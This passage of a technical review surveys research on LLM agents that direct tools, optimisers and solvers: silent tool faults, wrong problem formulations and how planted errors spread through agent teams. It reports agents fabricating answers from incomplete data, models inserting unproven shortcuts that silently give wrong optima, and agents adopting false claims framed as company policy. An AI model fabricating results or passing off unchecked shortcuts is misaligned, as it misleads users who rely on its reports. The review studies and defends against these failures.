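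The Monitor helped much less with incomplete data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the language model's final check, the rate was 40.7%. The revenue answer, for example, passes the recalculation because the rows that the agent received do add up to $32,000.

An early version, in which a language model judged whether an answer was fabricated, often raised false alarms. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. The code checks also rejected some correct answers, such as totals that the agent had converted into another unit, but Kaynar and colleagues do not count these rejections. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the Monitor reduced fabricated answers by 6.9 points and correct answers by 5.7 points.

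*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) presents a program that checks each tool result as it arrives. The program derives rules from earlier runs in which the tools worked, for example that a price is always positive or that an end date never comes before a start date. If a result breaks a rule, the program adds a note that identifies the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent can ignore the note.

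The notes were tested on 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, using two DeepSeek V4 models and two Qwen 3.7 models. They raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. With the notes added, 62 runs went from failure to success and seven went from success to failure. Notes that left out the list of other tools gave no improvement, so an agent that learns of a problem also needs to know what else it can try. Without the notes, the DeepSeek models completed 27 of 160 runs with reasoning switched off and the same number with a large reasoning budget.

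The rules caught 79.6% of silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of correct results. At these rates, if only one result in 100 is faulty, about 63% of the alarms will be false. In 114 paired runs without a fault, the versions with and without notes each succeeded in five cases where the other failed, so the false alarms had no clear overall effect.

The rules were less effective against faults modelled on real incidents, catching about 46% of them. These faults were written by someone who had not seen the rules. The rules caught 25 of 30 faults where a number or category was wrong, but only 6 of 27 where the fault was inside a piece of text.

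Silent faults are hard to count because people can only report faults they have noticed. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, classified 57,240 discussions from public tool projects. About 71% of the failures they used were explicit errors, and 19% were wrong or unusable content without an error message. The true share of these silent faults is probably higher. When the researchers injected this mixture into 25 tasks, the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of their two models, gpt-oss-120B, kept no greater share of its normal score than the 20B version.

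### Applying the results to an optimiser

These studies mostly broke files, databases, web searches, calculators and online services. None tested the strongest models available in late 2026. No published study seems to have corrupted the output of a Bayesian optimiser to see whether a language model would notice. The closest tests involved the robot's object detector and movement planner, where GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached F1 scores of at most 69 and 65.

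We can therefore only infer that an orchestrator would often trust a badly fitted surrogate, but the inference is reasonable because a bad fit resembles the incomplete revenue table. The surrogate might predict a yield of 62%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, for a setting that really yields 40%. This prediction would have the right format, look plausible and come with no error message, and a language model would find it harder to check than a sum. A bad fit would be especially damaging in the early Sara, which left every decision to the surrogate.

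However, an optimiser is easier to check than most of the tools in these tests. Its predictions come with a measure of uncertainty, diagnostics show how well it predicts past results, and the next experiment provides a result to compare with the prediction. An orchestrator that uses these checks may do better than an agent that receives half a table.

Some systems guard against part of the problem. In *STaSBO* (2026), the software tries several surrogates and reports the ones it could not fit to the language model, which cannot choose them. If no surrogate is usable, the software stops before running another experiment. This catches failed fits, but a surrogate can fit without an error and still predict badly. Chang and colleagues' rules use the surrogate to check the language model's proposals, so a bad surrogate would make two of those checks unreliable.

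A simple check in code would save each prediction before the experiment and compare it with the result. This requires no extra experiments. If the stated uncertainty is right, about 95% of results should fall within two standard deviations of the prediction. Among ten results, two or more would fall outside that range by chance about 9% of the time, and four or more about 0.1% of the time. If too many results fall outside the range, the orchestrator could refit the surrogate or ask for help.

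Fault injection could show whether orchestrators need such a check. Researchers could alter the surrogate's predictions in some campaigns and leave them unchanged in others, then count how often the agent questions the predictions in each group. The unchanged campaigns are needed to distinguish an agent that detects bad predictions from one that often questions good ones too.

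## Tests of whether the tool was given the right problem

In silent misuse, the tool works but the orchestrator gives it the wrong problem, whereas the experiments in the previous section broke the tool itself. Silent misuse is easiest to measure with mathematical solvers, because an expert can write a correct version of each problem, called a reference formulation, to compare with the language model's version. A formulation consists of variables (the quantities to choose), constraints (the rules a plan must obey) and an objective (the total to maximise or minimise).

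### A missing limit

Suppose a workshop earns 3 for each table and 2 for each chair. It can make at most four items, of which at most two can be tables. With *x* tables and *y* chairs, the formulation is:

maximise 3*x* + 2*y*

subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 4, *x* ≤ 2, *x* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ 0

The best plan is two tables and two chairs, which earns 10. If the language model leaves out the limit on tables, the solver plans four tables and reports 12 as the optimum. That is the right answer to the problem the solver received, and it looks better than the true optimum.

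Changing the limit reveals the omission. If the workshop could make at most three tables, the correct formulation would give 11, from three tables and one chair. The faulty one would still give 12 because it omits the limit. The tester doesn't need a reference formulation, but must know that the limit should affect the answer.

An unnecessary constraint has the opposite effect. If the model adds a rule that the workshop can make at most one chair, the solver returns two tables and one chair, for 8. Adding a constraint to a maximisation problem never raises the reported optimum, so omitting one never lowers it. A missing constraint can therefore produce a plan that breaks a real rule, while an extra one can produce a plan that is allowed but poor. An extra constraint can also make the solver report that no plan exists, which is the only one of these results that explicitly warns the orchestrator.

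### What error messages can fix

Many systems return the solver's error messages to the language model and ask it to try again. This feedback exposes errors such as a crash or constraints that no plan can satisfy. *SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes these from errors in programs that run but return a value for the wrong problem. The missing limit on tables produces no error message, so the model is not prompted to correct it. Peran and colleagues report that only 21–31% of failures are pure coding errors.

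Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, measured the gap between programs that run and programs that give the correct answer on 190 retail problems. Each problem asks for a stock plan under several interacting rules, such as product expiry, storage limits and substitution between products. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs that ran and returned a plan for 91.1% of the problems, but the total cost was correct for only 0.5% (one problem). Strict grading explains little of this gap, because accepting costs within 1% of the reference instead of 0.01% raised the share correct only to 3.7%.

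One possible mistake in these problems is to leave out the constraint that the shops start with no old stock. The solver can then use unlimited free stock, and the total cost drops to almost nothing.

Lian and colleagues also asked DeepSeek to work through each problem in four stages, and many of its programs then failed to run. Feedback on the errors raised the share of programs that ran from 53.2% to 97.4%, but the share with the correct cost rose only from 3.7% to 5.8%.

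### ReLoop's behavioural check

ReLoop also looks for missing parts by changing the numbers, but by much more than in the workshop example. The language model first lists the limits, demands and costs that should matter. The software then multiplies each capacity by 0.001 or each demand by 100, for example, and solves the problem again. If the optimum changes by less than 5%, ReLoop treats that part as probably missing and prompts the language model to repair it. It takes no action on changes of 5% to 30%, and counts anything larger as evidence that the part is present.

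Cutting the workshop's limit from 2 tables to 0.002 lowers the correct formulation's optimum from 10 to about 8. This is a 20% change, so ReLoop would leave it unchanged. The faulty formulation's optimum stays at 12, which triggers a repair.

The table shows the share of problems for which the system found the correct optimum as Lian and colleagues added each of its parts. MAMO-ComplexLP is a set of 203 shorter problems, where mistakes are more often limited to one constraint or cost.

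| System | Claude Opus 4.6, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2, retail | Claude Opus 4.6, MAMO | DeepSeek-V3.2, MAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 22.6% | 0.5% | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| With the four-stage prompt | 31.1% | 3.7% | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| With error feedback as well | 31.1% | 5.8% | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| With the behavioural check as well | 31.1% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 62.6% |

The four-stage prompt accounts for all of Claude's rise from 22.6% to 31.1% on the retail problems, although Peran and colleagues credit the behavioural check. The check did help on MAMO, where it corrected 11 of Claude's programs and made two correct ones wrong. Lian and colleagues think the check failed on the retail problems because the models had misunderstood their whole structure. When a formulation is wrong throughout, its result can still change plausibly when one number changes.

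Another possible reason is a safeguard that undoes any repair changing the optimum by more than 4%. This protects correct programs from bad repairs but can block good ones. In the workshop example, restoring the limit lowers the optimum by 17%, from 12 to 10, so the rule as described would remove the limit again.

### False alarms

A correct formulation can also fail ReLoop's check. Suppose the workshop can also make up to two stools, which earn 1 each and count towards the four items. The best plan includes no stools, so cutting the limit on stools changes nothing, and the check wrongly reports the limit as missing.

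Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, ran their own version of ReLoop's check on 326 correct formulations, and it flagged 54.9% of them. They tested only the detection step, without ReLoop's safeguards. When they used the check to filter eight candidate programs per problem on an easier part of MAMO, it removed many correct candidates. The final choice was right for 29.8% of problems, compared with 43.6% for a simple majority vote.

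Li and Hai's own tests flag a formulation only when it responds to a change in the problem in a way that is mathematically impossible for a correct formulation. For example, raising a limit can never make the best plan worse. If the workshop also had to make at least one table, a limit of zero tables should leave no possible plan, so a formulation that still returned a plan would have to be wrong. The tests flagged none of the 326 correct formulations.

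However, Li and Hai's tests miss more faults than the ReLoop-style check. Li and Hai removed one constraint from a correct formulation in 846 cases. The ReLoop-style check flagged 86.8% of these, and their own tests flagged 42.9% when they could use the reference formulation. Without the reference, their tests flagged none, because the list of constraints to test then comes from the formulation itself, which lacks the removed one. The tests would also miss the original workshop error. A limit of zero tables still allows a plan of four chairs, and an optimum that stays the same does not break the rule about raising a limit.

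The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that the software knows what each number means. In practice, a language model reads the description and labels each number as a capacity, a cost and so on. Li and Hai examined 155 flagged formulations whose optimum was correct, and found that 76.8% of the flags came from wrong labels and the other 23.2% from real faults in the formulations.

A second language model can review the formulation instead. In a test on 132 altered and 60 correct formulations, a majority vote of five answers from DeepSeek-V4-flash flagged 93.2% of the altered ones and 11.7% of the correct ones. This is a good result, but the harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. *ORPilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing such formulations, warns that a reviewer could trigger a retry that turns a correct solution into a wrong one. Li and Hai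 suggest acting on mathematical violations first and treating the language model's objections as advice.

### The right answer from the wrong formulation

Most of these studies count a program as correct if its optimum matches the reference, but a wrong formulation can pass this test. Suppose the limit on tables is 5 instead of 2. The workshop can make only four items, so a program that omits the limit still finds the correct optimum of 12. If the workshop reuses that program after the limit drops to 2, the program will plan four tables.

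Wrong formulations often still give the correct optimum. Of 5,545 formulations that Li and Hai deliberately damaged, 23.8% did so. In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), experts examined 6,292 formulations written by language models. Among those that gave the correct optimum, up to 31.1% were wrong, depending on the language model.

*Draft-and-Audit Reinforcement Learning for Optimization Modeling* trains a language model to write a formulation and then check it for missing constraints, wrong numbers and unsuitable variable types. According to its abstract, the feedback depends only on whether the final program gives the correct answer, so the training could also reward a faulty formulation that happens to give the right number.

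*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the formulations themselves. Its software represents each one as a graph, with a point for every variable and every constraint. A line joins each variable to every constraint that contains it, and is marked with the variable's coefficient in that constraint. The software gives each point a label based on its own numbers, then repeatedly updates the label using the labels of neighbouring points. If the two graphs end up with different sets of labels, the formulations differ. In the workshop example, the faulty formulation's graph has no point for the limit on tables, so the difference shows up immediately.

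Two different graphs can sometimes end up with the same labels. Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove a condition under which this cannot happen, and their software checks for that condition. The method ignores differences in names and order, but no others. For example, it would reject a formulation that replaces *x* ≤ 2 with *x* + *s* = 2, where *s* is the unused part of the limit, even though both versions allow the same plans. It also needs a reference formulation, so it is more useful for testing language models than for checking a new problem.

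Peran and colleagues report errors in 15–54% of the reference answers in benchmarks of this kind, so some correct formulations count as failures.

### Solvers that do not suit the problem

Li, Guo and colleagues sort the errors by whether they affect the objective, the variables, the constraints or the program. For example, a model may change "exactly two" to "at most two", or write a constraint correctly in the equations and then omit it from the code. Program errors include incompatible solver settings.

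A solver can be wrong for a problem because it treats whole items as divisible. If a van carries 10 crates and there are 25 crates to move, a solver that allows fractions will return 2.5 vans. The fraction is easy to notice in that answer, but not if the program reports only the total cost. A solver that only climbs to the nearest peak is also a poor match for a problem whose outcome has several peaks. It can stop at a poor plan without reporting an error, even if the formulation is correct.

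The OptArgus detector uses a separate language-model agent to look for each kind of error, then combines the findings. It raised fewer false alarms on correct formulations than a single agent, and was better at finding errors in formulations written by language models. It doesn't need a reference formulation, but it still relies on a language model's judgement.

### Search shortcuts

An orchestrator can also make a correct formulation wrong by trying to speed up the solver. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,577 instances of 100 kinds of problem, such as scheduling and packing. Three language models wrote programs in three forms: their own search algorithm in Python, a Python program that passes constraints to the solver OR-Tools, and a description in the constraint language MiniZinc, also solved with OR-Tools.

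Each language model wrote every program twice. The first prompt asked only for a correct program, and the second also asked for ways to make the search faster. The models could revise programs that crashed or ran too slowly, but got no feedback on whether the answers were correct. The table shows the results for the first prompt, with a limit of 256 seconds per run.

| Form of program | Correct, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Correct, GPT-5.3-Codex | Correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Share of returned answers that were correct |
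|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python alone | 29% | 63% | 61% | 61–86% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 44% | 70% | 72% | 84–89% |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 30% | 52% | 54% | 89–93% |

Using the solver from Python gave the most correct answers. MiniZinc programs returned fewer answers but more reliable ones, partly because MiniZinc rejects some badly formed programs before they run. The best choice therefore depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

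The forms also failed in different ways. Python alone often returned plans that met the constraints but were inferior, because the model's own algorithm stopped before finding the best one. The solver programs rarely did this, and their wrong answers mostly broke the constraints of the real problem.

Wang, Song and colleagues examined 750 such cases from the Python programs that used OR-Tools. In 38%, the model had dropped one or two constraints from a long description. Another 36% arose because the answer format was ambiguous, which is partly a fault of the test. In 16%, the model had treated the problem as a more familiar one. In the remaining 10%, it had misread special values in the data, such as a zero that marks something other than "no connection".

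Asking for speed brought little benefit, as the median speed-up, where there was one, was only 3–12%. With OR-Tools in Python, DeepSeek's share of correct answers fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, and the share of its returned answers that were correct fell from 83.9% to 67.8%. For the two stronger models, neither measure changed by more than 3.6 percentage points for any form of program.

Models often add a limit to make the search smaller, which is safe only if the limit always leaves at least one best plan. In the workshop example, a model might reason that tables earn more than chairs and allow at most one chair, which lowers the optimum from 10 to 8. DeepSeek added unproven limits in 19 of its 99 programs with OR-Tools, and the share of correct answers in those programs fell by an average of 6.7 points. GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 11 programs and gained 2.8 points, because its limits were usually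 valid.

Other shortcuts replaced a complete search with an approximate one, or added so many redundant constraints that they slowed the solver. In two MiniZinc programs, GPT-5.3-Codex replaced the search for the best plan with a search for any plan that reached a value it had assumed to be optimal. The share of correct answers in those programs fell by an average of 33 percentage points.

The paper advises using language models mainly to define the problem, and checking any shortcuts separately. The case for avoiding shortcuts is strong for DeepSeek-V3.2 but weak for GPT-5.3-Codex, which gained one or two points from them on average in all three forms. Newer models may write better shortcuts. A valid shortcut never changes the optimum, so a simple check is to solve a few small cases with and without it.

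### Comparing the equations with the program

Language models often write a problem as equations first and then as a program. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes an exact way to compare the two. Its software searches for a plan that one version allows and the other forbids. If the workshop's equations include the limit on tables but the program omits it, four tables and no chairs is a plan that only the program allows. The software can then rebuild the program from the equations. If both versions allow the same plans and rank them in the same order, they describe the same problem.

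This covers every possible plan, whereas ReLoop tries only a few changes. It works for linear problems with fixed numbers, but large ones can take too long. With a ten-second limit, the software reached a decision on nearly all problems with fewer than 100 constraints, but on only 4 of 14 with 1,000 or more.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 18,204 outputs from Qwen2.5 models, which are now old. The method raised the share of outputs whose equations and program matched from 43.2% to 88.2%, and the share with the correct answer from 27.1% to 40.2%. Of the 16,053 pairs that matched afterwards, only 7,308 (46%) gave the correct answer. Agreement between the equations and the program is therefore weak evidence that either is right, because the same language model wrote both and can omit the same requirement from both.

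A more direct test is to compare the program with the user's original request. *SAC-Opt*, another method from 2026, reconstructs the requirements from the program, compares them with the original description, and corrects only the parts that differ. It raised average accuracy by 7.7% on seven datasets.

### Checks for Bayesian optimisation and reward design

None of these studies tested Bayesian optimisation or reward design, which usually have no reference formulation. Some of the checks should still apply there, because they require only a few facts about how a correct set-up behaves.

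An orchestrator can check that an optimiser applies its search limits by temporarily tightening one and requesting proposals. If it cuts the maximum amount of a reagent from 10 to 1 and any of ten proposals still exceeds 1, the optimiser is not applying the limit. This check uses no laboratory time. To check whether the optimiser is maximising or minimising, the orchestrator can enter two invented results, such as yields of 30% and 60%, and request the best one. An optimiser set to minimise by mistake will return the 30%. This second test needs a separate copy of the log, because invented results would distort the surrogate just as predictions recorded as observations would.

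A trial run on a problem with a known answer can test more of the system. *VeriSimpl* uses a solver to generate simplified cases for checking a formulation. For Bayesian optimisation, the orchestrator could replace the laboratory with a simple formula with a known best setting, then run the whole script. If the search moves away from that setting, the script may be swapping two inputs or reversing the goal.

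ReLoop's main test carries over less well because it requires finding the exact optimum before and after a change. Widening a search range cannot lower the best possible yield, but it can lower the best yield found in 20 experiments, since the optimiser has more settings to search. A worse result after widening the range therefore does not prove a mistake. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because two training runs with the same reward can produce different policies.

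A reward is easier to test before training. The orchestrator can describe a few outcomes that a person can rank, calculate the reward for each, and check whether the rewards give the same order. Suppose the reward for the pouring robot is 10 minus the number of seconds taken. A careful pour in eight seconds earns 2 and a spill in three seconds earns 7, so the reward puts them in the wrong order. The same test would have found the problem in Hösch and colleagues' team game, where the reward favoured killing over winning. The test covers only the outcomes that somebody thinks of, so the trained policy may still exploit the reward in another way.

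SAC-Opt's approach could help with both Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning. A second language model, given only the search settings or the reward code, could describe the task in plain language for the user to compare with the original request. The comparison would reveal a forgotten limit on reagent use or a reward that leaves out spills. It would not reveal a requirement the user never mentioned, such as a temperature above which a reagent breaks down, unless the user thought of it while reading the description.

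## Measurements of how errors spread through a system

Some researchers measure how errors compound by comparing different arrangements of agents on the same tasks. Others plant a known error and follow it from agent to agent. Nearly all of these studies test teams of language models rather than language models that direct optimisers or solvers.

### Five arrangements of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

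- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator gives subtasks to three agents and checks their results, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate the task for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also exchange messages directly.

They tested these arrangements with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools and about the same total amount of text, an average of 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per task. A team therefore could not do better just by reasoning more, and every message between agents left less text for the task itself.

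| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Trace-level amplification | Failures relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues measure error amplification in two ways. Task-level amplification is a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and the single agent failed 53.4%, which gives the 1.18 in the table. Trace-level amplification estimates, from the text of the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause. It was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a team with a coordinator. The 17.2 cannot be a ratio of task failure rates, because 17.2 times 53.4% exceeds 100%.

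Kim and colleagues explain the gap between 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for the centralised team by saying that independent agents' mistakes go straight into the combined answer, while a coordinator can catch some of them first. This is plausible, but the measure is hard to interpret. Independent agents have the highest figure even though they never exchange messages, and the paper records no coordination failures for them. The centralised team also completed no more tasks than the single agent.

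In a statistical analysis of all the results, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on success. Kim and colleagues think that efficiency and coordination overhead explain the differences better. However, they gave each arrangement a single value of each measure across all the benchmarks, so the analysis had little information to separate the causes.

### Tasks that suit a team

Teams did about as well as single agents on average across the six benchmarks, but the results varied greatly between benchmarks. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score.

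| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 5 | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 3 | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 16 | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 2 | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 7 | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 4 | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, a centralised team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study a company's official filings while another read news about regulation and a third assessed the effects on operations. The steps in the planning tasks depend on one another. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, inventory and crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting needed one, and used much of its limited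 text allowance on messages between them. Independent agents scored lowest on the planning tasks, at 17.0%.

Kim and colleagues also report a penalty for teams on tasks with many tools, because coordination uses up text that the agents need for operating the tools. The evidence for this is weak, because the effect is statistically significant if all 260 results count as independent, but not if the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The sign of the effect is also puzzling, since it would usually mean that the more efficient arrangements, such as the single agent, do relatively worse as the number of tools grows. The benchmark with 16 tools showed only small differences between arrangements, and the largest losses were on a benchmark with four tools.

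*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim and colleagues, fits a formula that explains about 37% of the variation in success in data not used to fit it (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler formula that uses only the language model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little. An earlier version of the paper covered 180 combinations and four benchmarks, and its abstract gives an R² of 0.513, so the fit became worse when the tests became more varied.

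The full formula is better at selecting an arrangement, and selected the best one in 87% of the held-out cases. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models, it selected the hybrid team every time, which was never the best arrangement.

They consider their most robust finding to be that teams help little once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table is consistent with this, since no team gained more than 5.6% on the three benchmarks above that level. The stricter statistical test supports the finding less well than they suggest, because the effect that survives it shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too.

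### Where an error enters

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in teams of three or four agents, built with six popular software frameworks. The error, in the first agent's instructions, was a plausible but outdated notice about a data source moving. The researchers then counted the agents that adopted it at each step. An agent counted as adopting the error if it repeated the notice as fact or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the notice to reject it.

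In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error by the end. In the sixth, an average of 89% did. Some teams had an agent that reviewed the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread. In chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, the error advanced one agent at a time. In teams with a coordinator, the share of agents with the error jumped as soon as the coordinator adopted it.

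In the two frameworks with a coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached all the agents. An error planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

The 100% figures probably overstate the risk from ordinary mistakes, because the notice was in the models' instructions, which developers train them to follow. Xie and colleagues also put false claims into ordinary messages between agents. A plainly stated claim rarely affected the final result, except in one framework on rule-following tasks, where it affected 46.7% of runs. When the message presented the claim as company policy, it affected the final result in 85–100% of runs in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth. An error therefore spreads much more easily if it seems to come from an authority. This matters for tools because an orchestrator often has good reason to trust a tool's output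 more than its own guess.

Xie and colleagues model the spread like an infection. If each message containing the error has a probability *β* of passing it on, an agent that reads *k* such messages in one round adopts the error with probability

1 − (1 − *β*)ᵏ

In a test with five agents that could all read one another's messages, the best fit for *β*, the chance that an agent adopts the error after one message, was 0.37. At that value, the chance rises to 84% after four messages, even if all four repeat the same original mistake.

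The model also gives a warning rule that an error will grow at first if *βρ* is greater than *δ*. Here *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round, and *ρ* (the spectral radius of the network) measures how strongly the connections between agents can amplify it. The rule fails for a one-way chain, where *ρ* is zero. It predicts no growth, but the error reached at least 89% of agents in both chain frameworks.

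Early correction also saves work. When the researchers intervened at the second step of a run, one round of work already contained the error, compared with an average of 3.9 rounds at the sixth step. Xie and colleagues describe this as growing resistance to correction, but the figures measure only how much work somebody would have to redo, not whether agents become less likely to revise their conclusions.

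### Who repeats an error

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how each agent affects an error, which counting the agents that hold a false belief does not show. They ran the same questions with and without a planted error and compared what each agent read and wrote in the two runs. An agent has stopped the error if its input changes but its output stays the same, and has amplified it if a small change in its input leads to a large change in its output.

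One study tested three Qwen models in six kinds of team, on questions that require facts from several documents. A factual error in the material that all the agents received lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error in a single agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Like Xie and colleagues' result for coordinators, this suggests that errors are most dangerous in material that the whole team reads. In a system that directs tools, that material could be the task description or the shared log of results.

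The damage from an error also depended on how the team was arranged. With the 14-billion-parameter model, an error in the shared material cut accuracy from 38% to 8% when the agents were densely connected, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in rounds of feedback.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict how a planted error would affect the whole team from measurements of single agents. They estimated how strongly errors in each agent's input appear in its output, and combined these estimates along the path from the planted error to the final answer. For example, if one agent passes on half of an error and the next passes on 40% of what it receives, 20% of the error reaches the final answer.

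Across test conditions, the method's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean exactly the right order. A formula that linked the planted error directly to the final answer averaged 0.47. The method was only slightly better than this formula at predicting the size of the effects, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is therefore more useful for finding the weakest arrangement than for estimating the harm.

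The same approach can help find the source of a fault. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, and their method identified it in 77% of cases. Picking the agent whose output had changed most worked in only 43%, because the outputs of later agents also change when they receive bad input. The disabled agent returned a message that no answer was available, so a less obvious fault, such as a wrong number that looks normal, could be harder to trace.

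Studies of this kind use another language model to judge what each agent wrote, and the judge can make mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored a study of three travel-planning agents, in which the researchers had made the booking agent use the wrong destination. If another agent pointed out the mistake, the judge had counted that agent as making it, so the error seemed to spread when the agent had caught it.

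Yu and colleagues compared their main judge with two stronger models. The judge agreed well with these models on factual errors but less well on invented claims. However, the comparison did not cover the older scoring method that produced the predictions.

### Fewer decisions for the language model

Another way to limit the spread of errors is to give the language model fewer chances to make them. Narasimhan (*Less Is More*, 2026) tested this on static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. A typical task is to find out whether text typed by a user can reach a database. Joern can do this, but queries must be written in its own language, which few people know.

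The language model handled 20 tasks in three ways. In the first, it wrote the query itself. In the second, it filled in a form with fixed fields, such as the query type and the start and end of the path, and an ordinary program turned the form into a query. In the third, it could call five tools over up to ten steps. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 72B got the right result.

| Method | All tasks | Code structure | Data flow | Combined |
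|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the query | 43.3% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Model fills in a form | 58.3% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 44.4% |
| Model calls tools freely | 25.0% | 38.1% | 19.0% | 16.7% |

Free tool calls used about eight times as much text as the form on average, and the form solved every task that they solved. The form worked less well with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which filled it in wrongly in 35–47% of runs.

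Compounding error could explain the poor result with free tool calls. Narasimhan points out that runs averaged 4.8 steps, so even 90% accuracy per step would give a success rate of only about 60%. But he also calls this explanation "structural rather than experimentally isolated", and nobody measured the accuracy of each step. If compounding were the only cause, a 25% success rate would require about 75% accuracy per step.

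Several other things could have contributed. In 8 of the 60 runs, the model was still exploring when it reached the ten-step limit. Sometimes a tool returned the right result but the model misreported it in the final answer. The scoring was also stricter in practice for free tool calls, because it compared the model's own text with the expected output. A more lenient comparison raised the score from 25% to 35%. The form also had an advantage because Narasimhan wrote the program behind it to cover all 20 tasks. A new kind of question would have required more programming.

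The comparison therefore supports using a fixed form when the possible requests are known in advance. It is weaker evidence about open-ended work and about current models, which are several generations newer. A better test of how errors compound would keep the same tools and vary only the number of steps a task needs.

### Whether a hierarchy helps

The argument against a hierarchy is that each handover can introduce a mistake. Kim and colleagues found misunderstandings between agents at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, an error that cannot occur with a single agent. A coordinator can also spread its own error to all the other agents, as happened in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

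In a hierarchy, the agent at the top can also catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the final result. In Kim and colleagues' traces, errors from forgotten context had a rate of 8.3% in centralised teams, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested teams with a deliberately faulty member. Accuracy fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in teams of equals and 23.7% in chains. The paper attributes the smaller drop in hierarchies to the top agent, which sees several versions of the answer and can compare them. The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

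Both arguments can be right, because a coordinator can correct its workers' mistakes but also makes its own. Suppose three workers each do one part of a task and are wrong 10% of the time. Without a coordinator, all three parts are right 73% of the time. If a coordinator repairs 80% of the workers' mistakes but spoils 5% of tasks itself, the success rate rises to 89%. If the workers are wrong only 2% of the time, the success rate is about 94% with or without the coordinator, so adding one doesn't help. This may partly explain why teams helped so little on tasks that a single agent already did well.

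A strong coordinator cannot fully make up for weak workers. In Kim and colleagues' browsing test, GPT-5 directing agents that used the much smaller GPT-5 nano completed 19% of tasks. GPT-5 nano directing GPT-5 agents completed 21%, and a team with GPT-5 in every role completed 34%.

Checking messages for errors helps only if the system also blocks the errors it finds. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictory ones back for correction. On average, it kept planted errors out of the final result in 89–94% of runs, depending on its settings. When the filter checked claims but did not block them, only 3% of runs stayed free of the error, about the same as the 2% with no filter.

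### When the subordinate is an optimiser

The figures for teams of language models, 17.2 and 4.4, do not apply directly to an orchestrator that calls a Bayesian optimiser, because Kim and colleagues count a language model with tools as a single agent.

A deterministic optimiser avoids some errors that a language model can make, such as misreading a message, overlooking a logged result, or accepting a claim because it sounds official. Given the same data and settings, it returns the same proposal, so an engineer can replay a campaign and find the call where it went wrong. Many optimisers use random numbers, but fixing the random seed makes them repeatable too.

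The same properties make the optimiser worse at catching mistakes. A language model may flag an implausible temperature limit, but an optimiser will do so only if somebody has programmed a check. In terms of the infection model, an error in the set-up always passes to the optimiser, which never drops it. The orchestrator holds the same position as the coordinator, from which planted errors spread furthest.

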